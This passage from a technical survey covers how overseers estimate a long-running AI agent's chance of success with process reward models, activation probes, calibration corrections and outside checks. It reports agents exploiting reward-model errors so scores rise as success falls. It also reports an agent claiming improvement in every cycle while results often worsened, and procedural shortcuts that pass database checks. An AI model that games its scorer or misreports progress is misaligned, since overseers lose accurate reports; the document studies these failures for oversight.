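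In one experiment, the agent learned to exploit the PRM's errors. After 400 training steps, its success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while its PRM score kept rising. Choudhury also trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree when this happened, but all their scores rose together.

Averaging over runs that pass through the same state works in a small text game because states repeat. Two billing agents will almost never have the same history after 600 steps, so each average would contain a single run. An overseer could instead restart the agent several times from a saved copy of the project, but each new run might take another 400 steps. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone and tried again.

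### Learning from the model's own later scores

Xi and colleagues published a different AgentPRM in November 2025. It needs only complete runs, because it uses temporal-difference learning, in which the model's later scores help to correct its earlier ones. Let $M_t$ be the PRM's current score after step $t$. The difference between neighboring scores is $\delta_t = M_t - M_{t-1}$, with the actual outcome in place of the score after the last step. Leaving out discounting for time, the new target for step $t$ is

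$$\hat{Q}_t = M_{t-1} + \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\lambda$, which Xi and colleagues set to 0.95, gives less weight to changes further in the future.

Suppose an untrained PRM scores the successful comment run at 0.30, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.60 after its first four steps. It lowers the score at step 2 because it wrongly treats the login detour as a step backward. The differences from step 2 onward are −0.10, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.40, the last being the increase from 0.60 to the outcome of 1. The target for step 2 is 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.95² × 0.10 + 0.95³ × 0.40, or about 0.92, so training raises the detour's score. Failed runs lower it, and over many runs the score should settle near the true chance of success.

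The target is a weighted average of the outcome and the PRM's existing scores. At step 2 of this short run, the outcome has 86% of the weight. A hundred steps before the end of a run, it would have only 0.6%. The experiments used runs of at most 20 rounds, so they don't show how well the method works over hundreds of steps.

Xi and colleagues train the PRM on two errors at once:

$$L = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(M_t-\hat{Q}_t\right)^2}_{\text{promise}} + \beta\underbrace{\left[(M_t-M_{t-1})-(\hat{Q}_t-\hat{Q}_{t-1})\right]^2}_{\text{progress}}$$

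The promise term penalizes a wrong estimate of the chance of success, and the progress term penalizes a wrong estimate of how much the step changed that chance. The weight $\beta$ was 1 in the experiments.

Suppose the targets are 0.36 after step 1 and 0.72 after step 2. One PRM gives 0.46 and 0.82, and another gives 0.46 and 0.62. Both are off by 0.10 at each step, so they have the same promise loss. But the first gets the rise of 0.36 right and has no progress loss, while the second shows a rise of only 0.16 and has a progress loss of 0.04. The progress term is therefore lower for the PRM that is better at comparing steps. It doesn't correct scores that are all too high by the same amount, an error that matters more to an overseer than to a program choosing the next action.

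Xi and colleagues tested the PRM with beam search, which tries several actions from each position and keeps the highest-scoring positions. The table shows results for keeping eight positions and trying eight actions from each. The benchmarks are the WebShop online shop; BabyAI, a grid world with doors and keys; and TextCraft, a crafting game. The figures are average rewards for BabyAI and success rates for the other two. The process value model is a baseline trained by assigning each step the final reward of its run.

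| Agent model | Scoring model | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Outcome reward model | 8.0 | 78.8 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Process value model | 57.5 | 88.1 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AgentPRM | 62.5 | 90.4 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Process value model | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

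AgentPRM came first in every column, but some leads are small. Each benchmark had only 90 to 100 test tasks, so the 0.7-point lead on BabyAI with the larger model could easily be chance. The 19-point lead on WebShop is much less likely to be chance. Temporal-difference training also did better than a PRM trained on 16 rollouts from every step, which reached 70.5% on WebShop and used 1.9 times as many tokens for its training data.

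These results show that the scores can rank alternative actions from similar positions, but not that they are well calibrated. Trained scores often need a separate correction before an overseer can read them as probabilities.

Choudhury and Xi et al. tested their AgentPRMs on different benchmarks, so we can't tell from their success rates which is better. *SPA-RL* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2025) compares a new method with Choudhury's on ALFWorld, and reports success rates of 79.1% for the new method and 73.9% for Choudhury's. But the 73.9% matches Choudhury's first-round result, including the breakdown by type of task, and Choudhury's method reached 88.1% in the third round.

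SPA-RL gives each step a contribution and trains the contributions to add up to the final reward. The training penalizes only errors in the final total, so for any single run, five contributions of 0.20 are as good as a single contribution of 1 at the last step. The model has to learn a sensible division by comparing many runs, and a running total of 0.6 may not mean that 60% of the work is done.

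### Progress advantage

In June 2026, Oh and colleagues proposed a step score called progress advantage, which requires no new training. Many developers start with a reference model and improve it through reinforcement learning. If this training made an action more likely, the action presumably leads to more reward on average. Progress advantage measures the change in probability as the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the action.

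Suppose the reference model goes to the login page 50% of the time and comments immediately the other 50%, while the trained model goes to the login page 80% of the time and comments immediately 20%. The log ratio is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for going to the login page and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for commenting immediately.

The link to the advantage comes from the usual training objective, which rewards success but penalizes the model for moving away from the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In each state, the trained model chooses its probabilities to maximize

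$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[Q(s,a) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right]$$

where $\beta$ now sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the action value:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}$$

Here $V(s)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it equals the best total the model can achieve from that state after paying the penalty. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

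$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s) = A(s,a)$$

The result still holds when users and tools respond unpredictably, because $Q$ already averages over what might happen next.

The proof assumes that training reached the optimum and that the reference model gives every action some probability. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can hardly test the first assumption, because developers seldom publish their full training records. The advantage also depends on the reward the developer used, which may have little to do with billing software. Even with perfect training, it would measure how much better an action is than the model's usual choice, so every step in a run could score well even if the run had no chance of success.

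Computing the score requires the probability of every token under both models. This rules out most commercial agents, whose developers don't release the reference model. The true reference is often missing even for open models, so Oh and colleagues generally used a published base model instead. To test the effect of this substitution, they used the score to choose one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles in Sokoban, a box-pushing game. The chosen attempt succeeded every time with the true reference, but with the base model the success rate was only 4.1 percentage points higher than with random choice.

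The researchers also used the score to predict which customer-service runs on τ²-bench had succeeded. The table compares its AUROC with that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged the same runs without special training.

| Agent model | Airline: progress advantage | Airline: Sonnet 4.6 | Retail: progress advantage | Retail: Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B | 0.865 | 0.615 | 0.690 | 0.852 |
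| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.678 | 0.899 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.715 | 0.864 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.799 | 0.715 | 0.664 | 0.656 |

Progress advantage beat Sonnet in three of the four airline comparisons, and Sonnet did better in three of the four retail ones. With only 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, small differences mean little. Oh and colleagues also chose the best way of combining token scores for each application, which favors their method. However, they report that a single fixed rule still beat the other baselines. All the runs were complete when they were scored, so the test doesn't show how early the method can predict failure.

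ThinkPRM-14B, a PRM trained on reasoning problems, had an AUROC of 0.292 on Qwen3-14B's airline runs, so it usually scored failures above successes. A PRM trained on one kind of task may not work on another.

A model other than the agent's own can produce the score. Oh and colleagues used the two versions of Gemma4-4B to score airline runs by the two Qwen models, with AUROCs of 0.754 and 0.727. An overseer whose agent runs on a closed model could try the same approach on the agent's transcripts, but would have to check the scores against known outcomes before relying on them.

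### Models that output a percentage

Some models directly estimate how much of a task is done, mainly from robot or video data. The robot model in *To Err is Robotic* (2024) learned from expert demonstrations to predict what share of the time had passed, in 2% bins. That share is simple to calculate, but if the first of four steps takes 70% of the time, the model learns to predict 70% when only one step is done.

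Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress*, count steps instead. Their model, R²VLM, watches a video a few seconds at a time and keeps a written list of the steps it has and hasn't seen completed. To create its training data, the researchers took expert demonstrations with a start and end time for each step. If the expert has completed $k$ of $n$ steps and is a fraction $f$ of the way through the next, the label is

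$$p = 100 \cdot \frac{k+f}{n}$$

Halfway through the third of four steps, for example, the label is 62.5%.

A model trained only on these videos might learn that later frames always mean more progress. The researchers therefore paired some videos with instructions for a different task that shared only the first few steps. If the video shows someone slicing and frying a potato but the instructions are to slice and chill it, the label stops rising after the slicing.

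R²VLM's progress estimates were off by an average of 2.19 percentage points on ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks, and 19.25 points on Ego4D, a set of real videos of people at work. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to messier scenes and to people doing the same task in different ways. GPT-5's average error was 18.35 points on ALFRED and 25.04 on Ego4D, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 16.27 and 28.22. If true progress were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, always answering 50% would give an average error of 25 points, so none of these models was very informative on the real videos.

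This percentage is close to what many people mean by progress, but it doesn't measure the chance of success. A robot that completes four of five steps and then breaks the cup it needs has still done 80% of the steps. The training videos show experts who finish the task, so they contain few examples of such failures. A similar model for the billing service would need many recorded rewrites with the start and end of each feature marked. It would also miss any feature left off the list.

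### Reading success from a model's activations

An agent's activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, may contain information that its answers leave out. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) recorded the activations at the end of each action, averaged them over the run, and trained a probe to predict success. The agents used three open coding models on short tasks in Bash, SQL and Python.

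For the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the probe had AUROCs of 0.814, 0.842 and 0.711 on the three kinds of task, compared with 0.743, 0.743 and 0.655 for the best method based on the probabilities of the model's words. The probe adds almost no computation, but the overseer needs access to the model's activations. The probe also averaged over complete runs of at most ten turns, which is a much easier test than predicting the outcome of an unfinished run.

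*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on the activations of small models during runs on TextCraft and WebShop. In most comparisons, the probes predicted failure from the first round, well before the agents' visible behavior did. With Llama-3.2-3B on WebShop, the probe became informative only after the first two rounds.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, October 2026) offered a less encouraging explanation for such results. A probe can get a high score by recognizing hard tasks, without detecting that anything has gone wrong. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks ten times each and solves one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a 90% chance of success and every run of the second a 10% chance has an AUROC of 0.90, although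 it uses nothing from the run it is scoring. Among attempts at the same task, its AUROC is 0.50.

To separate the two, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used ten attempts by each of two open models at each of 500 software tasks. They trained probes on the activations after one, three, five and ten turns, and compared successes only with failures by the same model on the same task. The average AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other, barely better than chance. Probes on the same activations identified the code repository the agent was working on almost perfectly, so they could detect information that was present.

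Mammen and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues both pooled runs from many tasks, so their probes may have succeeded partly or entirely by detecting how hard each task was. But Ruan and colleagues also used smaller models, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that weaker agents' failures are easier to predict. Across 17 models, a predictor based on visible behavior had a within-task AUROC of 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest.

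Prediction may also improve later in a run. In another set of runs, all at least ten turns long, the within-task AUROC of a behavior-based predictor rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. None of these tests covers steps anywhere near 600. Mid-run signals can also change quickly. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that an agent's uncertainty partway through a search was of limited use for predicting failure, because agents often dropped one line of search and started another.

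A score that mostly reflects difficulty can still help the billing overseer forecast, since a harder rewrite is less likely to succeed. But a low score of this kind is no reason to stop this run and start another, because a new run would face the same difficulty. To find out whether a score can detect a bad run, the overseer would need several attempts at the same rewrite, including successes and failures, but the existing record has only runs on similar services.

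## Why trained scores overstate the chance of success, and how to correct them

If a PRM gives the billing run a score of 0.80 at step 600, the overseer might read it as an 80% chance of success. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tested this interpretation on mathematics problems and found that leading PRMs usually scored too high, sometimes giving a score near 1 when the chance of success was near 0. Scores can be too high because of the training labels, a change of agent or task, picking the highest score, or training the agent on the score itself.

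### Labels that count any success

A hard label calls a step good if at least one rollout from it succeeds. Suppose the agent's true chance of success after a step is 10%, and the developer runs eight independent rollouts. Each one fails with probability 0.9, so all eight fail with probability $0.9^8 = 0.43$. The probability of a "good" label is therefore

$$1-(1-0.1)^8 = 0.57$$

A PRM that learns these labels perfectly will score such steps at 0.57, nearly six times the true chance. More rollouts increase the error, and with 32 the score is 0.97. Soft labels average the correct 0.10, although a single soft label from eight rollouts has a standard error of about 0.11.

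An overseer who knows that a PRM was trained on hard labels with $n$ rollouts can partly correct a score of $s$ by converting it to a chance of success of $1-(1-s)^{1/n}$. With eight rollouts, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a chance of only 31%. The formula is exact if all the steps that look alike to the PRM have the same true chance of success. Otherwise, its estimate is too low.

Human labels can inflate scores in a different way, because a wrong solution often contains many correct steps before its first mistake. In the large set of human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that training on such a mixture teaches a PRM to approve steps that merely look plausible. In their test, one leading model, Qwen-PRM-7B, accepted 95%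 of correct steps but rejected only 31% of wrong ones. Not every PRM has this bias. GenPRM-7B rejected 74% of wrong steps, though it accepted only 52% of correct ones.

### A different agent or a harder task

A PRM that learned from a strong agent's rollouts will be too hopeful about a weaker agent. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts. If $r$ is the score, $q_1$ is the chance of success for the agent that produced the training rollouts, and $q_2$ is the chance for the current agent, then

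$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2)$$

The first part is the PRM's own error. The second comes from the change of agent and would remain even if the PRM had learned perfectly. Suppose a strong agent would finish the billing service from its current state 70% of the time, and a cheaper one 45% of the time. A score of 0.72 is then 27 points too high for the cheaper agent. The PRM's error accounts for 2 of those points and the change of agent for the other 25.

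Qiao and colleagues tested both parts on problems that combine text and images. The errors were centered on zero when the problems and the rollout model matched the training data, but they were much larger on a set of geometry problems left out of training. When a small, weak model did the rollouts, the errors were mostly positive, especially on unfamiliar problems.

### Choosing the highest score

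When an overseer picks the run with the highest score, that score tends to overstate the run's chance of success, even if scores are right on average. Suppose every run has a 50% chance of success, and the PRM gives each one a score of either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. The average score is 0.5, which matches the true chance of success. But if the overseer picks the higher-scored of two runs, the chosen run has a score of 0.7 unless both runs scored 0.3, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average score is therefore 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.60. With eight runs, the average rises to almost 0.70, but the chosen run still succeeds half the time.

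The same thing can happen within a single run. If a controller accepts the billing service as soon as the score passes 0.90, then by step 600 it has had 600 chances to accept it because of a score that happened to be too high.

Real runs differ in quality, so picking the highest score also tends to find better ones. Agrawal and colleagues calculate the limit of this benefit for a scorer that simply passes or fails each candidate. If a fraction $p$ of the candidates are good, and the scorer passes all of those and a fraction $\alpha$ of the bad ones, the chance of picking a good candidate approaches

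$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha}$$

as the number of candidates grows. If 30% are good and the scorer passes half of the bad ones, the limit is 46%. A scorer that fails some good candidates but never passes a bad one has a limit of 100%, and just needs more candidates to get there. For this purpose, overestimates do more lasting harm than underestimates.

### Training the agent on the score

Reinforcement learning goes further by making the agent produce more of whatever the PRM overrates. Under the training objective described in the previous section, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each action by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an agent tests refunds before moving on, but skips the test 10% of the time. The PRM gives testing a score of 0.8 and skipping a score of 0.9, when skipping deserves 0.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, training raises the probability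 of skipping from 10% to 23%, whereas the correct score would have cut it to less than 0.1%.

This may explain why the agent in Choudhury's experiment got worse while its PRM score kept rising. An overseer should therefore monitor an agent by a score that was not used to train it.

Agrawal and colleagues tried to reduce the errors by training a PRM on pairs of right and wrong next steps from the same point. This cut the share of wrong steps it accepted from 69% to 47%. Their training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 0.2 to both would leave it unchanged. The method can therefore improve the ranking, but a score of 0.7 may still not mean a 70% chance of success.

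### The size of the error on mathematics problems

Park and colleagues measured this optimism on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on 60 harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They had six models write eight solutions to each problem, ran eight rollouts from every intermediate step, and compared the fraction that succeeded with the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

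One of their measures, the positive Brier score, penalizes only overestimates. It is the average of $\max(r-p,\,0)^2$, where $r$ is the PRM's score and $p$ is the fraction of rollouts that succeeded. If half the rollouts succeed, a score of 0.8 contributes 0.09 and a score of 0.2 contributes nothing. A PRM that always gave a score of 0 would get a perfect result, so this measure should be used with an ordinary calibration measure.

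The table shows three of the six models, before and after the correction that Park and colleagues developed.

| Problems | Model | Solved on first attempt | ECE before | ECE after | Positive Brier before | Positive Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| MATH500 | Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| MATH500 | R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.106 | 0.058 |
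| AIME | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 | 0.192 | 0.001 |
| AIME | Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.098 | 0.282 | 0.066 |
| AIME | R1-Qwen-7B | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.069 | 0.402 | 0.034 |

Before correction, overestimates made up 97% of the squared error for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME. On MATH500, the PRM overestimated the weakest model's chance of success the most, as one would expect. On AIME, however, it overestimated the stronger R1-Qwen-7B more, perhaps because a stronger model's wrong solutions look more convincing. An overseer therefore can't assume that a better agent's scores are more trustworthy.

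The correction reduced the ECE in all twelve combinations of model and problem set. The tiny error for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME is weak evidence that the correction works, because the model solved almost nothing and a PRM could achieve a low error by always giving scores near zero. Two of the twelve results got slightly worse on a variant of ECE that weights every bin equally.

### Predicting a low quantile

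The simplest correction is a fixed conversion table, such as "read 0.8 as 0.5". Park and colleagues fitted three standard methods of this kind to easier problems, and the methods typically failed on AIME. A fixed table gives every 0.8 the same correction, whether the problem is easy or hard. The researchers instead retrained a small part of the PRM, using 500 problems from the MATH training set, so that the correction could depend on the problem and the step.

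The retrained PRM gives three numbers for each step: the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the chance of success. Among steps that look alike to the PRM, the true chance should fall below the 10% quantile one time in ten. The table above uses the 50% quantile, or median. For quantile level $\beta$, which is unrelated to the training penalty above, the loss is

$$\beta \max(0,\, p-r) + (1-\beta)\max(0,\, r-p)$$

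With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.09 for a prediction that is 10 points too high and 0.01 for one that is 10 points too low. Raising the prediction by a small amount increases the loss by 0.9 times that amount for every case whose true chance lies below the prediction, and reduces it by 0.1 times that amount for every case above. These changes cancel when one case in ten lies below the prediction, so minimizing the loss produces the 10% quantile.

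Park and colleagues wanted a low quantile because they used the score to decide how many times to attempt a problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, reaching at least one success with probability $C$ takes

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

attempts, rounded up. Suppose two kinds of problem look identical to the PRM and are equally common, one with a 50% chance per attempt and the other with 10%. The mean is 30%, and for a target of 99% the formula gives 13 attempts. That is plenty for the easier kind, but the harder kind is then solved only 75% of the time. A low quantile would be 10%, which calls for 44 attempts and meets the target for both.

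Under this rule, Llama-3.2-1B made only about one attempt per MATH500 problem with the uncorrected PRM, and its accuracy was 23%. With the corrected PRM, the model averaged 41 attempts per problem and reached 46%, close to the 48% it achieved with a fixed 64 attempts.

When an overseer has a single run that is equally likely to be of either kind, its chance of success is the mean, 30%, not the low quantile. The low quantile indicates how bad the odds could plausibly be, which matters more when someone is about to promise a delivery date.

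### Full distributions and cautious averages

Separately predicted quantiles can contradict each other, for example by putting the 70% quantile below the 60% one. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids this by learning the whole distribution of the chance of success. Its method, conditional optimal transport, learns an order-preserving map from the PRM's scores to observed success rates, given the PRM's internal representation of the step. The overseer can then get any quantile without retraining.

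With the Qwen PRM, this reduced the ECE by an average of 70% on MATH500 and 52% on AIME, compared with 47% and 25% for quantile regression. But the comparison used a simplified version of quantile regression, and the MATH500 figures included problems from the training data. Large errors also remained, such as for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, where the ECE fell from 0.77 to 0.42 and nearly all of the remaining squared error came from overestimates.

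Qiao and colleagues use several scorers that share one underlying model. A second network gives more weight to the scorers it predicts will be reliable for the current step. The method then multiplies each weight by $e^{-r/\beta_2}$, where $r$ is the scorer's score, to favor lower scores. If three equally weighted scorers give 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and $\beta_2$ is 0.2, the normalized weights become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The combined score falls from 0.70 to 0.58.

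Across four visual reasoning benchmarks, this method lowered the average positive Brier score from 0.195 to 0.148 and the ECE from 0.257 to 0.186. A rival method that models the spread of the score but does not favor lower values had a positive Brier score of 0.215, worse than an ordinary PRM, which suggests that modeling uncertainty alone does not reduce overestimation.

The caution works only when the scorers disagree. If all three give 0.9, the result is 0.9 whatever the weights are. In Choudhury's experiment, all the PRMs' scores rose together as the agent got worse, so this method might not have helped there.

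### Whether the bias appears in agent runs

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and visual reasoning, where solutions are short and a program or another model can check the answer. There is less evidence on agents, and most of it is not about calibration.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs as helpful, neutral or harmful for *AgentProcessBench*. They then asked 20 general language models to label the same steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps and found the first error, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of runs. Fan and colleagues broke down the mistakes of two models, one closed and one open. Both labeled too many steps helpful and often mistook neutral steps for helpful ones. This suggests that the bias toward approval appears on agent runs too, at least when general models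 act as judges. The study did not test PRMs trained for this task.

The human labels also show why an average of step scores can mislead. In failed runs on BFCL, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, 64% of the steps were helpful, so even a judge that scored every step correctly would give such runs a fairly high average.

Other tests are of little use for estimating the size of the bias because they don't compare scores with how often the agent goes on to succeed. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) checks whether a PRM can tell a correct action from an incorrect one at the same point in a run, so a PRM that scored everything 0.3 too high could still pass. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) counts right and wrong verdicts on two sets of labeled runs by agents that operate desktop software.

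They also don't show how the bias changes over a long run. The runs in AgentProcessBench averaged between 3 and 16 steps, depending on the benchmark and the outcome. The best judge was most accurate on the benchmark with the longest runs, but the benchmarks differ in too many other ways to attribute this to length. *Last Step Matters* found that agents were overconfident by 46 percentage points halfway through a search and by 34 at the end, but a trained PRM might behave differently.

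Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested discrimination on longer coding runs in *Before the Rollout Ends*. They collected eight runs on each of 500 software repairs, then used OpenHands Critic, a model trained to predict whether a repair will pass its tests, to pick one run per repair based on the first 20 to 80 steps. The table shows how often the chosen run succeeded.

| How the run was chosen | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
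|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| Critic, first 20 steps | 57.8% | 64.2% |
| Critic, first 40 steps | 58.4% | 64.0% |
| Critic, first 60 steps | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| Critic, first 80 steps | 59.6% | 64.6% |
| Perfect choice | 76.2% | 78.6% |

The critic did about as well as chance, and showing it four times as many steps barely helped. Yao and colleagues suggest that trained scorers perform worse when the agent or its tools differ from those in the training data.

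Their own method did better, with 67.6% and 71.4% after 60 steps, although it also used the scores to decide which partial runs to extend. In it, a language model compares several partial runs of the same task, writes criteria that distinguish them, and scores each run. The scores only need to be right relative to one another, because an error shared by all of them cancels out. The method therefore suits an overseer with eight parallel attempts at the billing service, but not one who has a single attempt and wants to know whether to expect success.

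### What recalibration cannot mend

A correction that keeps the scores in the same order cannot fix a poor ranking. Park and colleagues found that another PRM, ReasonEval-7B, was fairly well calibrated even before correction. But when it chose among 64 MATH500 solutions by R1-Qwen-7B, accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 75.6% for a single attempt. Ma and colleagues likewise warn that their correction ranks no better than the underlying PRM.

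Rollouts are also hard to use on long tasks. Running eight from step 600 of one billing run could take 8 × 400 = 3,200 steps, and the estimated chance of success would still have a standard error of about 18 points if the true chance were 50%. Doing this for all 40 past runs that were still going at step 600 could take 128,000 steps, more than all 100 recorded runs used. It would also require a saved copy of every project, and it is impossible where the agent's actions can't be undone.

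Without rollouts, the overseer has only one outcome per run. That is enough to correct the average score, as with the agent's own estimates, but quantile regression no longer works as intended because every outcome is either 0 or 1. For any group of similar runs in which more than 10% fail, the 10% quantile is 0. According to Oh and colleagues, a PRM is hardest to build for the agents that most need step scores.

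All of these corrections also assume that somebody can tell which runs succeeded. Suppose five of the 20 billing runs recorded as successes had produced services that miscalculated tax. The true success rate would be 15 out of 40, or 37.5%, but a PRM calibrated on the recorded outcomes would average 50% and appear unbiased.

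## Checking claimed progress against the actual state of the work

When a billing run is recorded as a success, somebody still has to examine the service itself to find out whether it calculates tax correctly. The transcript is easier to get and contains some of the same evidence, because it includes the output of every tool the agent used, but that output can be out of date. Suppose the agent ran its refund tests at step 210, they all passed, and it then rewrote the tax calculation code that refunds depend on. The earlier results don't show whether refunds work now. The tests also miss any case the agent overlooked.

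A checker who judges from the transcript has both problems, however carefully they read it, but one who inspects the environment state can rerun the tests at step 600 and add their own. Either checker can be a person or a model; the difference is what they have access to. Anthropic's evaluator agent inspects the state by operating the finished program in a browser, while a manager who reads the working agent's closing summary is judging from the transcript.

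### Five kinds of outside check

| Check | In the billing example | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Run refund cases the agent has never seen | Writing good tests and keeping them from the agent | Behavior that nobody wrote a test for |
| Database comparison | Compare customer balances with the correct ones | Working out the correct final state | How the agent got there |
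| Use of the product | Issue, pay and refund an invoice on screen | Time for every session | Rare cases and features the tester never reaches |
| Live measurement | Count failed payments after launch | A release to real users, and a wait for data | Anything the metric leaves out |
| Human review | Ask an engineer whether to accept the code | Hours of skilled work | Inconsistent judgments, and faults that only appear in use |

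Hidden tests can also fail correct work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a task to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests called a function by a name that wasn't in the task description, so many valid solutions failed.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes ways to reduce both kinds of error. The benchmark, from the coding company Cognition, measures whether the maintainers of a software project would accept an agent's changes. Each task's creator writes a deliberately wrong solution and tries to get it past the tests, then writes an unusual but correct one to see whether the tests reject it. A language model can also adapt the tests to the names the agent chose. If the agent writes its own tests, the grader runs them on the original code, where they have to fail, because a test that passes both before and after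 a change doesn't detect that change. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, far more than most overseers could spend on one feature, but running new tests on the old code takes almost no effort.

Comparing databases works well when there is one correct final state, but it doesn't check how the agent reached it. A billing agent could get every balance right by typing the numbers directly into the database. Cao and colleagues, cited in Advani's study of false completion claims, found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that one customer-service benchmark had scored as successes.

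Live measurements come closest to what a product's owner wants, but they are slow and noisy. If 10% of visitors to a page sign up, reliably detecting a rise to 11% takes roughly 15,000 visitors per version of the page. An overseer can't collect that much data after every few steps of a run.

### An experiment that changed only the evaluator

All five checks take more work than having a model read the transcript, so it would be useful if a good enough model could replace them. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested whether one could, using an agent that edited a web app's sign-up pages to increase sign-ups. In each of a run's six cycles, the agent proposed a change and an evaluator either accepted it or had it rolled back. The agent, its tools and the task stayed the same throughout.

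The people signing up were simulated. A separate program, called the oracle, calculated the number of sign-ups from four properties of the current pages: whether they had a clear call to action, how large they were, how many steps the sign-up took and how long the text was. It used the same simulated visitors throughout a run, so a change in the count came from the pages and not from luck.

The agent could not influence or read the count. It ran on a network with no route to the oracle's network, and before each run the researchers confirmed that it couldn't fetch a secret string stored there. They also searched the agent's output for that string after every cycle and never found it.

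They compared three evaluators:

- The first relied on the agent's own claim. It accepted any cycle in which the agent had edited files and explained why the change would help.
- The second was a judge, a stronger model than the agent. It read the agent's summary, the complete files, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts, but not the sign-up counts. Its prompt told it to demand evidence, to reject by default and to be wary of decorative additions that make pages heavier.
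- The third had access to the oracle and accepted a change only if sign-ups rose.

The table gives the results of three runs with each evaluator. The pages started at about 33 sign-ups.

| Evaluator | Accepted when sign-ups rose | Accepted when they did not | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Peak sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own claim | 100% | 100% | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
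| Judge | 63% | 40% | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Oracle | 100% | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. An evaluator that trusts such claims accepts every change. In one run, trusting them did no harm at first, because the agent's first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three added a customer quote and similar touches, and sign-ups fell to 91, but the loop still recorded all six changes as improvements.

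The judge was stricter but not very accurate. The published rates imply that it accepted four of the ten changes that brought no gain and rejected three of the eight that brought one. Treated as scores of 0 and 1, its verdicts have an AUROC of about 0.61, which could be luck with only 18 cycles. It accepted a new banner and list of benefits as a clean change that would reduce friction, but sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had become too heavy. It rejected rewrites that raised sign-ups by 15 and 16 because it suspected them of breaking links.

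A judge with the complete files could work out how large a page was, but the files did not show how much page size mattered to these visitors. Park and Choi therefore ran a second task whose success could be checked from the files. The pages needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge made no mistakes on this task. The evaluator that trusted the agent still did badly, and half of the changes it accepted achieved nothing.

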